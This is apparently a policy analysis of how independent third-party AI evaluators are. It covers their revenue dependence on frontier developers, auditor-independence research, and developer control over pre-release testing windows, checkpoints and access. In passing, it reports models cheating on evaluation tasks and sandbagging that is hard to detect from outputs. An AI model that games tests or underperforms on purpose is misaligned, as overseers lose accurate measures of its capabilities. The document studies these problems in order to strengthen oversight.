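| 50 (September 2026) | $9.4 million to $18.8 million |

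Computing power is the least certain part of this estimate because evaluations of AI agents can use a lot of it, but developers may provide it for free.

The company's revenue could be well below these costs, because its investors can cover the difference. If it still had the full $80 million, it could support 50 people for more than four years without earning anything. Revenue could also be above the estimate, because a company can charge much more than its work costs. Headcount therefore doesn't set a minimum or maximum for revenue.

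The $80 million does matter for bargaining power, because a vendor with several years of cash can turn down a bad contract even if one developer supplies most of its revenue. But its investors might not tolerate losing its biggest client for long, especially if they had paid for fast growth.

Globes described four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as Irregular's customers, and Nevo said that the company also works with governments. If those are its only developer clients, the largest one's share depends on how much everyone else pays:

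| Revenue from governments and others | Largest developer supplies at least |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 10% |

For every developer to account for less than 10% of Irregular's revenue, governments and other customers would have to supply more than 60%. That seems unlikely, since its founders presented the company mainly as a partner of the big AI labs, but it is possible because a few government contracts could be worth more than many small evaluation projects.

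Accounts of when Google and OpenAI became Irregular's clients seem to conflict. Nevo told Globes, in an interview that touched on the company's testing failures that summer, that "Google and OpenAI have become our clients", which sounds as if both were new. But Irregular's 2025 announcement mentioned its evaluations in the system cards for OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and its founders were already talking about revenue from OpenAI. The Information also reported, when the company was two years old, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired it.

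Perhaps Nevo meant that the two companies had signed larger contracts, or the article shortened what he said. Taking him literally would distort the estimate for 2025. If Irregular's only developer clients that year had been Anthropic and one other, and together they supplied 80% of its revenue, the larger would have supplied at least 40%. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had together supplied that 80%, the largest would have supplied at least about 27%.

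Nevo also said that Irregular helps developers train their models to be safer. Some of its revenue from developers therefore comes from work other than evaluation, and a developer that disliked a test result could withdraw that work too.

### Gray Swan

The red-teaming firm Gray Swan has a longer customer list. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) announced a $40 million investment in the company and reported that it had more than 20 customers among frontier developers and large businesses, and that eleven recent system cards, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had cited its work. In *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, Madrona, which co-led the investment, also names Amazon and Google DeepMind as users.

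The announcement doesn't give the split between developers and other businesses. If Gray Swan had 21 customers that all paid the same, each would supply a little under 5% of its revenue. In practice, one developer's contract for pre-release testing could be worth more than a dozen small subscriptions, or a bank could be paying more than any developer. The evidence is compatible with five developers supplying 80% of the revenue, in which case the largest would supply at least 16%, or with their supplying 30%, in which case it would supply at least 6%.

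Madrona writes that Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions and other repeating payments, grew more than tenfold in two quarters. This measure normally leaves out one-off projects. Madrona gives no starting figure, and a tenfold increase from $100,000 would be only $1 million. After growth this fast, any year-old estimate of how much revenue comes from a few developers would be useless.

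Gray Swan's products suggest that it expects much of its growth to come from businesses that use AI. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI systems to find weaknesses, and Cygnal blocks dangerous behaviour while those systems run. Snowflake, a data company whose venture arm invested in Gray Swan, has built Cygnal into its own AI products.

Selling more to businesses would reduce the developers' share of Gray Swan's revenue, but it might not reduce the company's dependence on them by as much. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* describes the developer relationships as "a wedge into the enterprise". Business customers trust the company partly because OpenAI and Anthropic name it in their system cards. Madrona says that Gray Swan's red-teaming competition, Arena, has generated more than a million records of attacks, many against the most advanced AI systems, and that Shade and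 Cygnal build on that work. Gray Swan could therefore lose sales to banks and hospitals too if a developer stopped working with it.

Gray Swan also has a tie to OpenAI that wouldn't appear in any revenue figure. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. According to Wing, he chairs the four-person Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

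### Apollo Research

Apollo's accounts are hard to use even if you find the right ones. Its former nonprofit sponsor's accounts may combine Apollo's income with that of other projects, and Apollo's new company is private.

Apollo Research's change of structure may have created a misleading entry in the nonprofit's accounts. Apollo said that the new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price assessed by an outside valuation firm. If the payment appeared in the nonprofit's accounts, it would look like income, even though it didn't come from a client paying for an evaluation.

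Some developers likely pay Apollo Research, judging by what it has published. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators "should be fairly compensated for their work". *About Apollo* reports evaluations "for all major labs" in 2025, but doesn't give the number of labs or what any of them paid.

Apollo has other sources of money. It received a grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Investors put an undisclosed amount into the new company, which could also earn money from its monitoring product, Watcher.

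Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo had 15 to 20 employees. The cost assumptions used for Irregular would put Apollo's annual costs at $2.8 million to $7.5 million. Its costs may be higher now, because Apollo has opened an office in San Francisco and is hiring for its product.

For an organisation with this mix of funding, the developers' share depends on whether it is measured against sales or spending. Suppose that Apollo spent $5 million in a year, earned $1 million in fees from developers, had no other sales and covered the rest with grants and investment. Developers would supply 100% of its sales but pay for only 20% of its spending. An investor who wanted Apollo to support itself from sales would worry about the first figure, but the second is a better guide to how soon Apollo would have to lay people off if developers stopped paying. These numbers are invented, and Apollo's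 published information is consistent with very different ones.

### METR

METR says that AI companies supply none of its cash income. Readers could partly check this against its Form 990, where fees from a developer would appear as income from services, though a donation from a developer would be harder to spot.

Counting METR's free tokens as income would raise the developers' share above zero. With the 21 to 50 employees that Brundage and colleagues estimated, and the same cost assumptions as before, METR would spend roughly $4 million to $19 million a year. If the tokens were worth another $1 million, they would make up between 5% and 20% of METR's total resources. The $1 million is only an example, and the tokens' value is debatable because METR might use far fewer if it had to pay the list price.

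METR can still depend heavily on a few donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR has moved away from the largest philanthropic funder in AI safety and that several foundations now fund it, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. Losing a large donor could hurt METR as much as losing a large client would hurt Irregular, but the donor would usually not be the company whose model METR was testing.

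The table gives the range that the evidence supports for the largest developer's share of each evaluator's revenue.

| Evaluator | Evidence | Supported range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Founders' statement to Calcalist that developers pay; four developers named as customers; some government work | Probably at least 10%; at least 20% if four developers supply 80%; no useful upper limit | High that developers pay, low to moderate for the 10% minimum |
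| Gray Swan | More than 20 customers; five developers named by Madrona; credits in 11 system cards | From close to 0% to close to 100%; at least 16% if five developers supply 80% | High that it works with developers, very low for any narrower range |
| Apollo Research | Work for "all major labs"; a policy in favour of paying evaluators; grants and investment | From 0% to 100% of sales; less than 100% of all funding, because philanthropy pays for some work | Moderate that some developers pay, very low for the amount |
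| METR | Its statement that it takes no money from AI companies; free tokens from at least three developers | 0% of cash income; an unknown share of total resources | High for cash, though it rests mainly on METR's own statement; low for the value of the tokens |

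## What accounting research says about dependence on a large client

A vendor that hides a problem to keep its biggest client stands to lose if outsiders later find out. Accounting researchers have studied this trade-off for more than forty years, because companies also choose and pay their own auditors. Most studies of large audit firms in the US and Australia found no sign that the firms are more lenient with important clients, and several found that they are stricter. AI evaluators lack many of the conditions that could explain these findings.

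### DeAngelo's model

Much of this research builds on DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), which defines audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem in the client's accounts and reports it. Dependence on a client mainly threatens the reporting. An auditor that finds 90% of problems but reports only half of those it finds would report 45% of all problems.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, describe DeAngelo's account of how the dependence arises. An auditor learns a lot about a new client in the first year, which makes later audits cheaper. Auditors competing for the client therefore bid less than the first audit will cost them and expect to make the money back later. The winning auditor then earns a quasi-rent, as the owner of the printing press did, which the client can threaten to take away by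 changing auditors.

But an auditor that gives in risks losing its other clients if people discover that it hid a problem, because an audit from a discredited firm does little to reassure those clients' investors. The quasi-rents from those clients act as a "collateral bond" against cheating. An auditor with many clients has more to lose, so DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent.

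With legal liability added, the argument fits in one line. Hiding a problem at client *i* pays when

Q_i > π(λ·ΣQ_j + L)

Q_i is the quasi-rent from that client, ΣQ_j is the total quasi-rent from all the others, and π is the chance of exposure. If exposed, the auditor would lose a share λ of the other clients' business and pay L in damages and fines. The formula assumes that the auditor would lose client *i* by reporting the problem and keep it by staying quiet.

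Suppose every client is worth 1, the chance of exposure is 20%, and exposure would cost the auditor half of its other business.

| Clients | Liability | Expected loss from hiding | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | 1.9 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 1.3 | No |

Without liability, honesty is more profitable than dishonesty only if the auditor has more than 11 clients. With four clients, honesty is more profitable if liability is above 3.5 or the chance of exposure is above two thirds. The threat of a lawsuit or good inspection can therefore make up for having few clients.

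Having many clients does little to keep an auditor honest if one client is far bigger than the rest. Suppose the auditor has twenty clients, one worth 5 and the others worth 1 each. Hiding a problem at the big client would save 5 at an expected loss of 1.9, so the auditor would gain by hiding it. Hiding a problem at a small client would save only 1 at an expected loss of 2.3. The auditor would therefore be lenient only with the big client, which matters most to investors.

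Simunic and Stein doubted parts of DeAngelo's argument. Nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a problem very vague. They also thought DeAngelo gave too little attention to what clients want. Some managers will pay more for a strict auditor because they need to convince investors that they are honest, and such clients wouldn't necessarily leave an auditor over bad news.

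### Are auditors lenient with important clients?

Researchers can't observe the problems that auditors hide, so they look for indirect signs of leniency. One is that the auditor didn't issue a going-concern opinion, a public warning that a company may not survive the next year. Companies are more likely to change auditors after receiving one. Another is large accruals, the part of reported profit that hasn't arrived as cash. Some accruals are normal, but they depend on managers' estimates, so managers can use them to make profits look better. Researchers usually estimate a company's normal accruals and call the rest discretionary or abnormal.

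In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) studied 6,747 US companies that the Big Five, the largest accounting firms, had audited for the 1996 financial year. They matched each company to the local office that signed its audit report, then compared the company's sales with those of the office's other listed clients.

Among 2,439 companies that had made a loss or were losing cash, 224 received a going-concern opinion. Companies were more likely to receive one if they were more important clients of their auditor's local office. Based on estimates in the study's September 2000 draft, raising a client's share of the office by 20 percentage points would have increased its chance of receiving the opinion from 9% to 11%. The difference was small and narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence from accruals was stronger. In a sample of 4,952 companies,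 more important clients had smaller discretionary accruals, which suggests that their auditors gave them less freedom to adjust their profits.

The study's measure of client importance has a weakness. Reynolds and Francis didn't have data on fees, so they used the logarithm of each client's sales. On their scale, a company with sales of $10 billion counts for only about 1.75 times as much as one with sales of $10 million, though the larger company would normally pay a far higher fee. A client's share of its office's total therefore depends mostly on how many listed clients the office had. The result held when they left out the smallest and largest offices, but it provides little evidence about a client that pays half of an office's fees.

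Francis, who held a professorship named for KPMG, one of the Big Five, sent the study to the Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, when it was considering banning auditors from selling consulting services to companies they audited. He wrote that there was no evidence that dependence on fees made auditors lenient. Just over a year later Enron collapsed, followed soon after by its auditor, Arthur Andersen. One scandal doesn't refute the study, but its result is an average over thousands of companies and can't rule out a few disastrous exceptions.

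Later studies could use actual fees. Chung and Kallapur (2003), in *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, divided the fees from each of 1,871 Big Five clients by the audit firm's US revenue and, separately, by an estimate of the local office's revenue. Neither ratio had a statistically significant association with abnormal accruals. They also found no significant association among companies where auditors should have been more tempted to give way, such as those with weak corporate governance.

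*Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?* (Li, 2009) compared going-concern opinions before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened the regulation of US auditors after Enron. In 2001, the share of an audit office's fees that came from a struggling company had no significant association with the company's chance of receiving a going-concern warning. In 2003, struggling companies that supplied a larger share were more likely to receive one.

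That strictness may not have lasted. Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions?*, extended the data to 2011 and found little association in the years after 2003. They concluded that auditors had probably reacted briefly to public scrutiny. In DeAngelo's terms, the scandal made exposure seem more likely, and auditors relaxed once scrutiny eased. Even then, they were no more lenient with important clients than with others.

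The clearest evidence of leniency comes from China. In *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China* (2010), Chen, Sun and Wu studied modified audit opinions, in which an auditor departs from the standard clean report. From 1995 to 2000, individual auditors were less likely to issue modified opinions to clients that were more important to them. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes gave investors more protection, they were more likely to issue them to such clients. Data on penalties imposed by regulators supported the finding.

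The Chinese auditors still wanted to keep their big clients after the reforms, but protecting them had become riskier. The model would predict this if π and L rose while Q_i stayed about the same. Other things also changed in China between the two periods, so the comparison can't prove that the reforms were the cause.

In *Client importance and audit quality*, Chen, Li and Chi studied the adjustments that Chinese auditors made to clients' accounts during the audit, which the public doesn't normally see. They found lower audit quality for clients that were more important to the partner in charge. The result suggests that auditors may give way to clients on matters that published opinions don't reveal.

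### Why the results differ

A large client is more valuable to its auditor but also riskier, so Q_i and L in DeAngelo's formula often rise together. Reynolds and Francis noted that a lawsuit over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value could have claimed more than any Big Five firm's annual worldwide revenue. A study may therefore find no leniency even though the auditor would give way to a big client if there were no risk of a lawsuit. The desire to keep the client and the fear of being sued offset each other in the audit data, but they may not in other settings.

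The signs of leniency are also ambiguous. An auditor worried about lawsuits might issue too many going-concern warnings, which would look like high quality in most of these studies. Auditors can also refuse clients, and if careful auditors turn away big companies with suspicious accounts, the big clients they keep will have better accounts than average, regardless of how strictly they are audited.

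The results also depend on whether researchers measure a client's importance to the whole audit firm or to the local office, which negotiates with the client and issues the report. Across a whole Big Five firm, the largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales of all the companies the firm audited, but in the data Reynolds and Francis used, the average client accounted for about 8% at its local office. An office that loses a big client may have to cut staff, and its partners may earn less, even though the loss would hardly affect the firm as a whole. When Reynolds and Francis measured importance across the whole firm instead, the association with going-concern opinions disappeared.

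The same reasoning applies to individual partners. Krishnan and Hossain (2017), in *Do Audit Partners Succumb to Pressure from Important Clients?*, point out that the partner negotiates the fee, settles disagreements with the client and decides on the opinion. A partner whose pay depends on a few clients could be under great pressure even if the firm has thousands. *Going-Concern Opinions* (2000) describes an experiment in which partners at firms that based pay on local profits were less likely to demand changes that would lower a client's reported income. The paper's own study of real opinions found no direct effect of pay plans, but the effect of client size depended on the firm's plan.

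Krishnan and Hossain used Australian data from 2003 to 2015, with 11,565 to 17,245 yearly observations depending on the test. Audit partners were more likely to issue going-concern opinions to clients that supplied a larger share of their fees, and those clients had smaller discretionary accruals. When the tests included a client's importance to both the partner and the office, only its importance to the partner was still associated with either outcome. Hossain, Coulton and Wang (2023), in *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels*, also found stricter reporting for clients that mattered more to the partner.

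Two of Krishnan and Hossain's other results are less comforting. In a small part of their sample, important clients were more likely to just meet or beat a profit target, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the numbers. Auditors who earned a larger proportion of their fees from non-audit services also issued fewer going-concern warnings. Krishnan and Hossain cite a British study that linked client importance to more restatements of accounts, and a Taiwanese study in which partners were more lenient with important clients only at firms outside the large international networks.

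Nearly all of these studies compare clients that differ in many ways besides their importance. Cao, Hu and Hao (2019), in *Does client industry importance affect auditor independence?*, came closer to isolating the effect by studying mergers between Chinese audit firms, which made some clients' industries less important to the merged firm. The more an industry's importance fell, the more independent the auditors became. A merger can also bring better staff and methods, but that would not easily explain why independence improved most in the industries whose importance fell most.

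### Evidence from credit ratings

Research on credit ratings supports the worry about large clients more strongly. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compares mortgage-backed securities from large and small issuers. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers, including those with the top rating, AAA. The large issuers' securities later lost more value. Investors apparently suspected that the agencies had rated their biggest clients more generously, and the later losses suggest they were right.

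Prices are indirect evidence, since investors could have had other reasons to distrust large issuers. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) examined the ratings themselves and, after controlling for credit risk, found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The advantage was larger for complex deals and during the credit boom.

Rating agencies had more freedom than auditors to be generous. A rating is a forecast, so an agency whose AAA security fails can blame bad luck, and US agencies had long been able to defend ratings in court as opinions. They also had the most room for judgement on the most complex deals. An AI evaluator's conclusion that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon is more like a rating than an audit of last year's accounts.

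### The 15% rules

Regulators and the accounting profession have warned against dependence on large clients even though researchers disagree about its effects. The Cohen Commission, which the American accounting profession set up in the 1970s, warned that auditors would find it harder to stay independent if one or a few clients supplied a significant part of their fees. Krishnan and Hossain note that Equity Funding, the company in a well-known fraud case the commission discussed, supplied more than 40% of its auditor's fees. By 2000, Australian guidance suggested that no audit office should regularly get more than about 15% of its fees from one client.

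The international ethics code for accountants also uses a 15% threshold for clients such as listed companies, banks and insurers. If one of these clients supplies more than that share of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the people who oversee the client's management. It must also consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before issuing its opinion. After five consecutive years above 15%, the firm normally has to give up the audit.

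Under the EU Audit Regulation, an auditor that receives more than 15% of its total fees from one client for three consecutive years must tell the client's audit committee and discuss how to protect its independence. The committee then considers whether another auditor should review the work before publication. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years.

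Neither rule treats 15% as the point where auditors become dishonest, and the research doesn't support a precise limit. Because the rules apply to the whole firm's fees, they mainly affect small audit firms and miss a global firm's office that depends on one client.

An AI evaluation vendor is usually small enough to have only one office, so a similar rule would affect it a lot. If no client could supply more than 15% of revenue, a vendor would need at least seven clients. Four frontier developers could supply at most 60% of its revenue, and five at most 75%. If the rule forced a vendor to give up a client after five years, the developer might struggle to find another specialist in the same risk. Requiring a review by another evaluator would be less disruptive, if the developer gave the reviewer access to the evidence.

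### Do AI evaluators have the same reasons to be honest?

Investors can sue an auditor who negligently approves false accounts, but people who rely on an AI evaluation have no established equivalent. With L close to zero, an evaluator has more reason to hide a problem. Reporting the problem may even create liability, if the evaluator's contract lets the developer sue over the release of confidential information. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practices, without creating a gap in liability. A law that stopped developers from suing over honest findings would make it safer to report problems, but if it blocked every claim against evaluators, it would also protect those who hide them.

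The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes-Oxley created, also inspects the work of firms that audit US listed companies. Nobody does this for AI evaluators, so Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors". Without one, confidential contracts make it harder to find out that an evaluator softened a result, which lowers π.

Outsiders can still expose some mistakes. If a red-teaming firm says a model's safeguards are strong, thousands of users will test them after release, and somebody may break them within days. But outsiders can't test a model that the developer uses only internally, or check what an evaluator saw of the company's monitoring systems. Even for a public model, an evaluator can argue that it tested a checkpoint that behaved differently. The more an evaluation depends on private access, the less likely outsiders are to catch an evaluator who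 hides a problem.

Accounting and auditing standards specify what an auditor must check and limit which accounts it can call clean. AI evaluators have much more freedom. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify them exist yet. An evaluator can soften its conclusion by choosing a less demanding test or describing a failure as an "early sign", without saying anything false. DeAngelo's model treats hiding a problem as a single choice, but an evaluator under pressure could make several choices, each too minor for anyone to call misconduct. The lack of standards also makes it easier to exaggerate a danger, so it doesn't always favour the developer.

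Evaluation vendors differ from auditors most obviously in the number of clients they have. The Big Five offices that Reynolds and Francis studied had an average of 13.5 listed clients each, and a worldwide firm's reputation to protect. An evaluation vendor may have only four or five developers as clients. In the earlier example, an auditor with five equal clients and no liability would expect to lose 0.4 by hiding a problem, well below the 1 it would save. Other customers, such as banks and governments, would add to the collateral if they cared whether the vendor was honest with developers.

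An evaluator inside a large consultancy, such as Faculty at Accenture, resembles a local audit office. If its managers' bonuses depend on keeping one developer as a client, the parent's thousands of other clients may not affect their decisions much. But a scandal could harm Accenture's other business, so headquarters has a reason to supervise the unit closely.

It's less clear what other developers would do if they learned that an evaluator had been lenient. An auditor's clients leave a discredited firm because their investors no longer trust it. A developer that wants to reassure customers or regulators has a similar reason to leave, but one that only wants an evaluator's name in its system card might not mind. It could even worry more about an evaluator that had embarrassed a competitor. If μ is the share of other clients' business that an evaluator would lose by reporting a problem, hiding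 pays when

Q_i + μ·ΣQ_j > π(λ·ΣQ_j + L)

With the earlier numbers and no liability, a μ of 10% would cancel the whole benefit of having more clients, so hiding would be profitable with four clients or four hundred. Nobody has measured μ for AI evaluators, and it could be zero. But DeAngelo's reassuring conclusion about large firms holds only if clients punish leniency more than bad news. Pooling developers' fees or assigning evaluators at random would make it harder for a developer to punish either.

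Selling other services to an audit client can also make an auditor dependent on that client. Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling certain services to companies they audit, and *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that AI evaluators not sell advice or fixes to the companies they evaluate. Under that recommendation, Irregular, which also helps developers train safer models, would have to choose between evaluating a developer and helping it with training. Dropping the extra work would lower Q_i, but it would also cut revenue that a small vendor may need to survive.

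For METR, Q_i is the value of continued access to a developer's models, including the free tokens, rather than a fee, and the collateral is mostly donors' money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to one developer is worth 1 to METR, its donors' support is worth 15, and a hidden finding has a 20% chance of being exposed. Hiding the finding would bring an expected loss of 1.5 if exposure ended half of that support, which is more than the access is worth, but only 0.6 if it ended a fifth. The collateral therefore deters METR from hiding findings only if its donors care enough about independence to leave when METR loses it.

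## Developer control of testing time, model versions and scope before release

A developer that gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model also decides how long that access lasts, which version it covers and how much the evaluator can see. These choices tend to make a model look weaker or safer than it is, though some can make it look more dangerous.

### How long the test lasts

An evaluator with only a few days to study a model might test it only with a weaker set-up. Getting a model's best performance, which evaluators call "elicitation", involves trying different instructions, tools and scaffolds, and a model can look much weaker with the wrong ones. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 2 hours 40 minutes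 with METR's usual scaffold and under an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, though METR couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks.

Evaluators also need time to find faults in their own tests. METR reviewed many failed runs by hand and found seven tasks that seemed broken or unclear. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to about 3 hours 28 minutes.

A rushed evaluator can also make a model look worse than it is. METR used an AI monitor to search 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed only 14. It also flagged seven runs in which the model might have been underperforming on purpose, all false alarms. On balance, though, a short window probably favours the developer, because an evaluator can check a suspicious result in hours but may need weeks to discover a new way to make a model fail.

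The known testing periods are short. METR got a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini two months later and wrote in their system card (OpenAI, 2025) that METR's work had spanned 15 days. METR still described this as "a relatively short time", in a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had tried only simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation to raise the scores.

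That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, a second-hand account that mentions that report, links the shorter tests to competition and says METR had noticeably less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's earlier flagship.

Usage limits can also reduce how much testing an evaluator can do in the days available. Axios reported that researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its limits.

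### Which version the evaluator gets

Tests of an early checkpoint can understate what the released model can do if the developer makes it more capable after testing. They can also overstate how easily the public could misuse the model if the developer later trains it to refuse dangerous requests.

According to its log of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, so only about two days of the two-week evaluation produced main results for that draft. METR published its report on 19 November.

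METR still managed hundreds of runs after the warning. A generous usage limit can therefore make up for some lost days, but staff still have less time to think about what they find.

OpenAI's o3 system card says that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, yet it also says that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints". Perhaps the launch candidates arrived too late for METR to repeat its work. Either way, an evaluator can receive the final model without being able to report results for it.

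### What the evaluator can see and change

A model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous task that it is able to do. If the evaluator counts each refusal as a failure, it will underestimate what the model can do. Testing the model without safeguards avoids this problem but doesn't show what an ordinary user could get the released product to do. An evaluator that wants to measure both needs access to both versions.

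The most demanding argument for access concerns theft. NTIA's *Facilitate appropriate access to AI systems for evaluation*, part of a US government report, quotes a comment from ARC, the organisation in which METR began, arguing that auditors need to simulate the access an attacker would have after stealing the model. A thief could fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), which can remove its refusals. An evaluator that can't fine-tune it may therefore understate what a thief could do with it. Neither METR's list of what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 nor its November 2025 log mentions fine-tuning.

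Access to the model's written-out reasoning can also change a result. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and this can be impossible to detect from its answers alone. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but OpenAI's system card acknowledged that signs wouldn't necessarily appear there. Undetected sandbagging would make a model look too weak, while undetected cheating would make it look too strong because the evaluator would count the cheating as success. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it marked cheating attempts as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, but it didn't consider either number reliable.

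Evaluators sometimes get access to a model's reasoning on terms that make that access hard to use. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the connections that showed the model's reasoning came without "zero data retention", a promise that the developer won't keep the data sent through them. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and said it hoped to cover all of its main tests in future. It didn't explain why it hadn't done so this time, but an evaluator with private test questions would have good reason not to run them on a connection where the developer could keep a copy.

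METR asked OpenAI about what it couldn't examine itself. OpenAI answered a checklist about the model, stating, for example, that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR wrote that it hadn't verified the answers and had assumed they were true. If either of these statements were false, the model would probably have looked weaker than it was.

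### What a small number of runs can rule out

A model that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting through ten runs without failing. More generally, if a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

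p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten clean runs are consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%. If the rate were any higher, ten clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. For larger numbers of runs, 3 divided by the number of runs, *n*, closely approximates this upper limit.

| Runs with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
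| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

The failure rates an evaluator can rule out depend on both the usage limit and the length of the testing window. An evaluator that can do 20 runs a day could complete 300 in 15 days and rule out failure rates above about 1%. In five days it could rule out only rates above 3%.

METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three invented scenarios that could tempt it to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die. The model never took the harmful action. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in any one scenario and an average rate of up to 9.5% across all three. METR noted that its sample was very limited and drew no confident conclusions from reading the model's reasoning.

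If ten runs produce no failures, the failure rate could be zero, and the result doesn't show that it is near 26%. But short tests are more likely to find no failures, and a reader who sees "no failures" without the number of runs will probably be more reassured than they should be.

The formula also applies only to the situation that the evaluator tested. METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all its attempts, but in 5 of 24 attempts at one task, which asked it to speed up software. Ten attempts spread across the whole set of tasks would probably have revealed no cheating, while ten at that one task would have had about a 90% chance of revealing it. Extra runs therefore cannot replace a wide range of tasks. METR similarly says that much of the uncertainty in its time horizons comes from which tasks it happens to include.

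### Which risks the test covers

Developers often have different evaluators test for different risks. For o3 and o4-mini, METR tested how well the models could work on their own, Apollo Research looked for deception, and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) tested hacking ability. The US government's institute covered hacking and biology. The UK government's institute covered both of those, plus chemistry and autonomy, and tested an early version of the safeguards.

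Dividing the testing among evaluators makes sense because they have different skills, but it can leave some risks that none of them is responsible for testing. A reader may then mistake the absence of bad results for evidence of safety.

Evaluators sometimes narrow the scope themselves. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered the dangers of AI greatly speeding up AI research and of AI surviving on its own outside human control. METR chose to leave out sabotage inside the developer, which it had covered for GPT-5 three months earlier. It explained that a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer, so limited access was apparently part of the reason.

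Cost can narrow the scope too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked to build a harder hacking test using unpublished software flaws. Buying information about one such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. One developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

### Documented terms

The table lists the better-documented cases. Its additional sources are METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) for GPT-5 and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The Google case is METR's first Frontier Risk Report.

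| Case | Window | Version | Access | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | From a week before release | Earlier checkpoint | Model access | Not the final model |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Part of OpenAI's internal results, with explanations | Short test, simple scaffolds |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Interim report to OpenAI six days before METR published | GPT-5 Thinking | Reasoning; answers to an assurance checklist | OpenAI reviewed the report, and METR removed some details |
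| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | Two checkpoints, with a late warning about a bug | Reasoning for some runs; checklist answers | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI's approval; several risks left out |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Review of a document, with no set test period before a release | No new model test | Non-public supporting material | Covered one section of the report |
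| Google's internal models, 2026 | Not tied to a release | Internal models | Reasoning; non-public evidence | Google approved which non-public evidence appeared |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not given | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Raw reasoning; set-up guide; questionnaire answers | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI's approval |

The Anthropic and Google cases are not pre-release tests, so they are little evidence of how either company treats an evaluator in the weeks before a launch. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations that METR did in partnership with developers from March 2023 to September 2026, ending with Claude Opus 5.5. All 12 covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

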